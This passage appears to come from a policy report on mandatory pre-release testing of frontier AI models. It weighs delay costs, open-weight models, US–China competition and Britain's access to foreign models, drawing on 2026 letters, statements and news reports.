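That loss is 56 times the $5 million cost of testing. If the outside testers work during the last three weeks of Northmere's own tests, they add only one week, and the loss falls to $70 million. Customers can keep using the old model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement. The law should therefore set a deadline for the decision and let outside testing begin early. Shortening the tests is a less attractive way to save time, since some evaluators told Axios that they already get days where they once had weeks.

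Some of this delay occurs even without a testing law. In August, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The record by December supports that description less, but a company deciding when to launch might still prefer a 30-day review with published rules to a request from officials that could come at any time.

Mandatory testing could also delay the repair of security flaws. If a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, each week of testing gives attackers with other tools more time to exploit them. But a general release would also give the model to some attackers, and maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's models had already found. A testing law could let vetted defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic already does through Project Glasswing, according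 to The Next Web. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers might not get access, and whoever chose the defenders could favor friends, so the law would need published criteria for admission.

### Open-weight models

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter against restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories in early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. A later list of signatories also includes Google and Meta, but not Anthropic.

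Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the economic case for open models. The companies argue that startups and universities can adapt an open model without training their own, that customers can run it on their own computers without depending on one supplier, and that more competition lowers prices. On safety, they argue that many outsiders can find and fix an open model's faults, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They warn that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure".

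They also concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they say nothing directly about compulsory testing and praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter is compatible with testing before release if a test result counts as a demonstration, but if somebody has to suffer the harm first, the protection will come after the developer has lost the power to withdraw the model.

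Anthropic drew suspicion by not signing the letter. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who had not signed was "far more interesting than who did". Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that closed developers stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. OpenAI later signed the letter.

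Amodei replied to the letter three days later in an Anthropic statement, *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that harmless open models are a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to face the same mandatory tests, with less capable ones exempt. He doubts that openness helps defenders in biology, because attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense takes years to organize.

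The same test would be harder to pass for developers that publish their models' weights. Northmere can pass a test of its safeguards by putting a filter between the model and the public. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter, because users can remove it. Evaluators would have to test the open model as a skilled attacker might modify it, and a very capable model might fail for that reason alone. The test could therefore amount to a ban on open weights for models above some level of ability.

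Treating open and closed models differently would reflect a real difference in risk, so it would not by itself prove that closed developers had captured the regulator. But the pass mark would matter a great deal to their competitors. Evaluators should compare an open model with what people can already download. Blocking a model protects almost nobody if an equally dangerous one is freely available, but delaying the first of its kind by even a few months could give defenders time to prepare.

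*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, also recommends a middle path, with openness where people can responsibly manage the risks and investment in public institutions' ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Better technical methods might make this easier. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which could make open models safer.

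### Would testing cost the United States its lead over China?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In July, Amodei wrote that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, could bring China "within a few months" of the American frontier. He has an interest in the subject because he wants the government to stop Chinese companies from distilling models like Anthropic's. But if either estimate is roughly right, a long review could use up a significant part of the American lead.

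The effect of a delay depends on whether it comes before a model's public release or before the company can use the model internally. If a company has to wait a month before release, its customers get the model a month later, but its researchers can still use it to build the next one. A month's wait before internal use is more serious because the delays add up. If each generation takes six months to build and then waits another month, a seven-month lead over Chinese developers would disappear after seven generations, or about four years, assuming they kept their pace. If automated research cut the building time to two months, the lead would disappear in 21 months.

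That is a good reason to keep any testing before internal use brief, or to let limited use continue under close monitoring. It is a weaker objection to testing before release. A Chinese company also can't distill a model it can't access, so delaying a release would delay some of the copying.

Amodei argues that America's lead over China depends more on chips. China can't make enough powerful ones, and he wants tighter controls on selling them to China. A rule on American releases would not affect that shortage or a model that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army, which he considers the most dangerous case. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be fully effective and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten it too.

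Some people building frontier AI want their governments to make it easier to slow down. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement on July 28 called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not promise to slow down alone, which suggests that they take the competitive pressure seriously.

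### Could Britain lose access to foreign models?

A country that imports its frontier models has a different worry, that regulation could end its access to them. Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC on December 6 that Britain might lose access if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

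Companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024, Meta kept its new Llama models that could process images out of the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules. But a single country can also get a company to change its product. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later after changing its privacy disclosures and controls. The case shows that a national market can give a government leverage, but it doesn't show how much, because those changes cost much less than a month of outside testing would.

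Britain can also lose access to new models without passing a law. In September, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that it had reversed its position by October 11. The episode weakens Reynolds's case for restraint, since voluntary arrangements left Britain dependent on the White House. It also supports his point that Britain has little control over the companies.

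Liam Byrne, the Labour member who chairs Parliament's business and trade committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A power to test in selected cases would delay fewer products than a duty to test every frontier model, though companies might find its use harder to predict.

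The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, took a different view. She called for independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement, including for open-weight models, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. She also compared the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with the £80 million budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is about £1 for every £25,000.

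The British government hopes to agree on shared standards through the Manchester Compact, a set of AI safety commitments it plans to pursue while it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of acting before the talks finish. If Britain, the EU and the United States accepted one another's test reports, a developer could do most of its testing once, and leaving the British market would save it little. Britain could also pass a law now that takes effect only when a larger market adopts a similar one. That would reduce the risk of Britain losing access, but British users would have to wait for another government to act.
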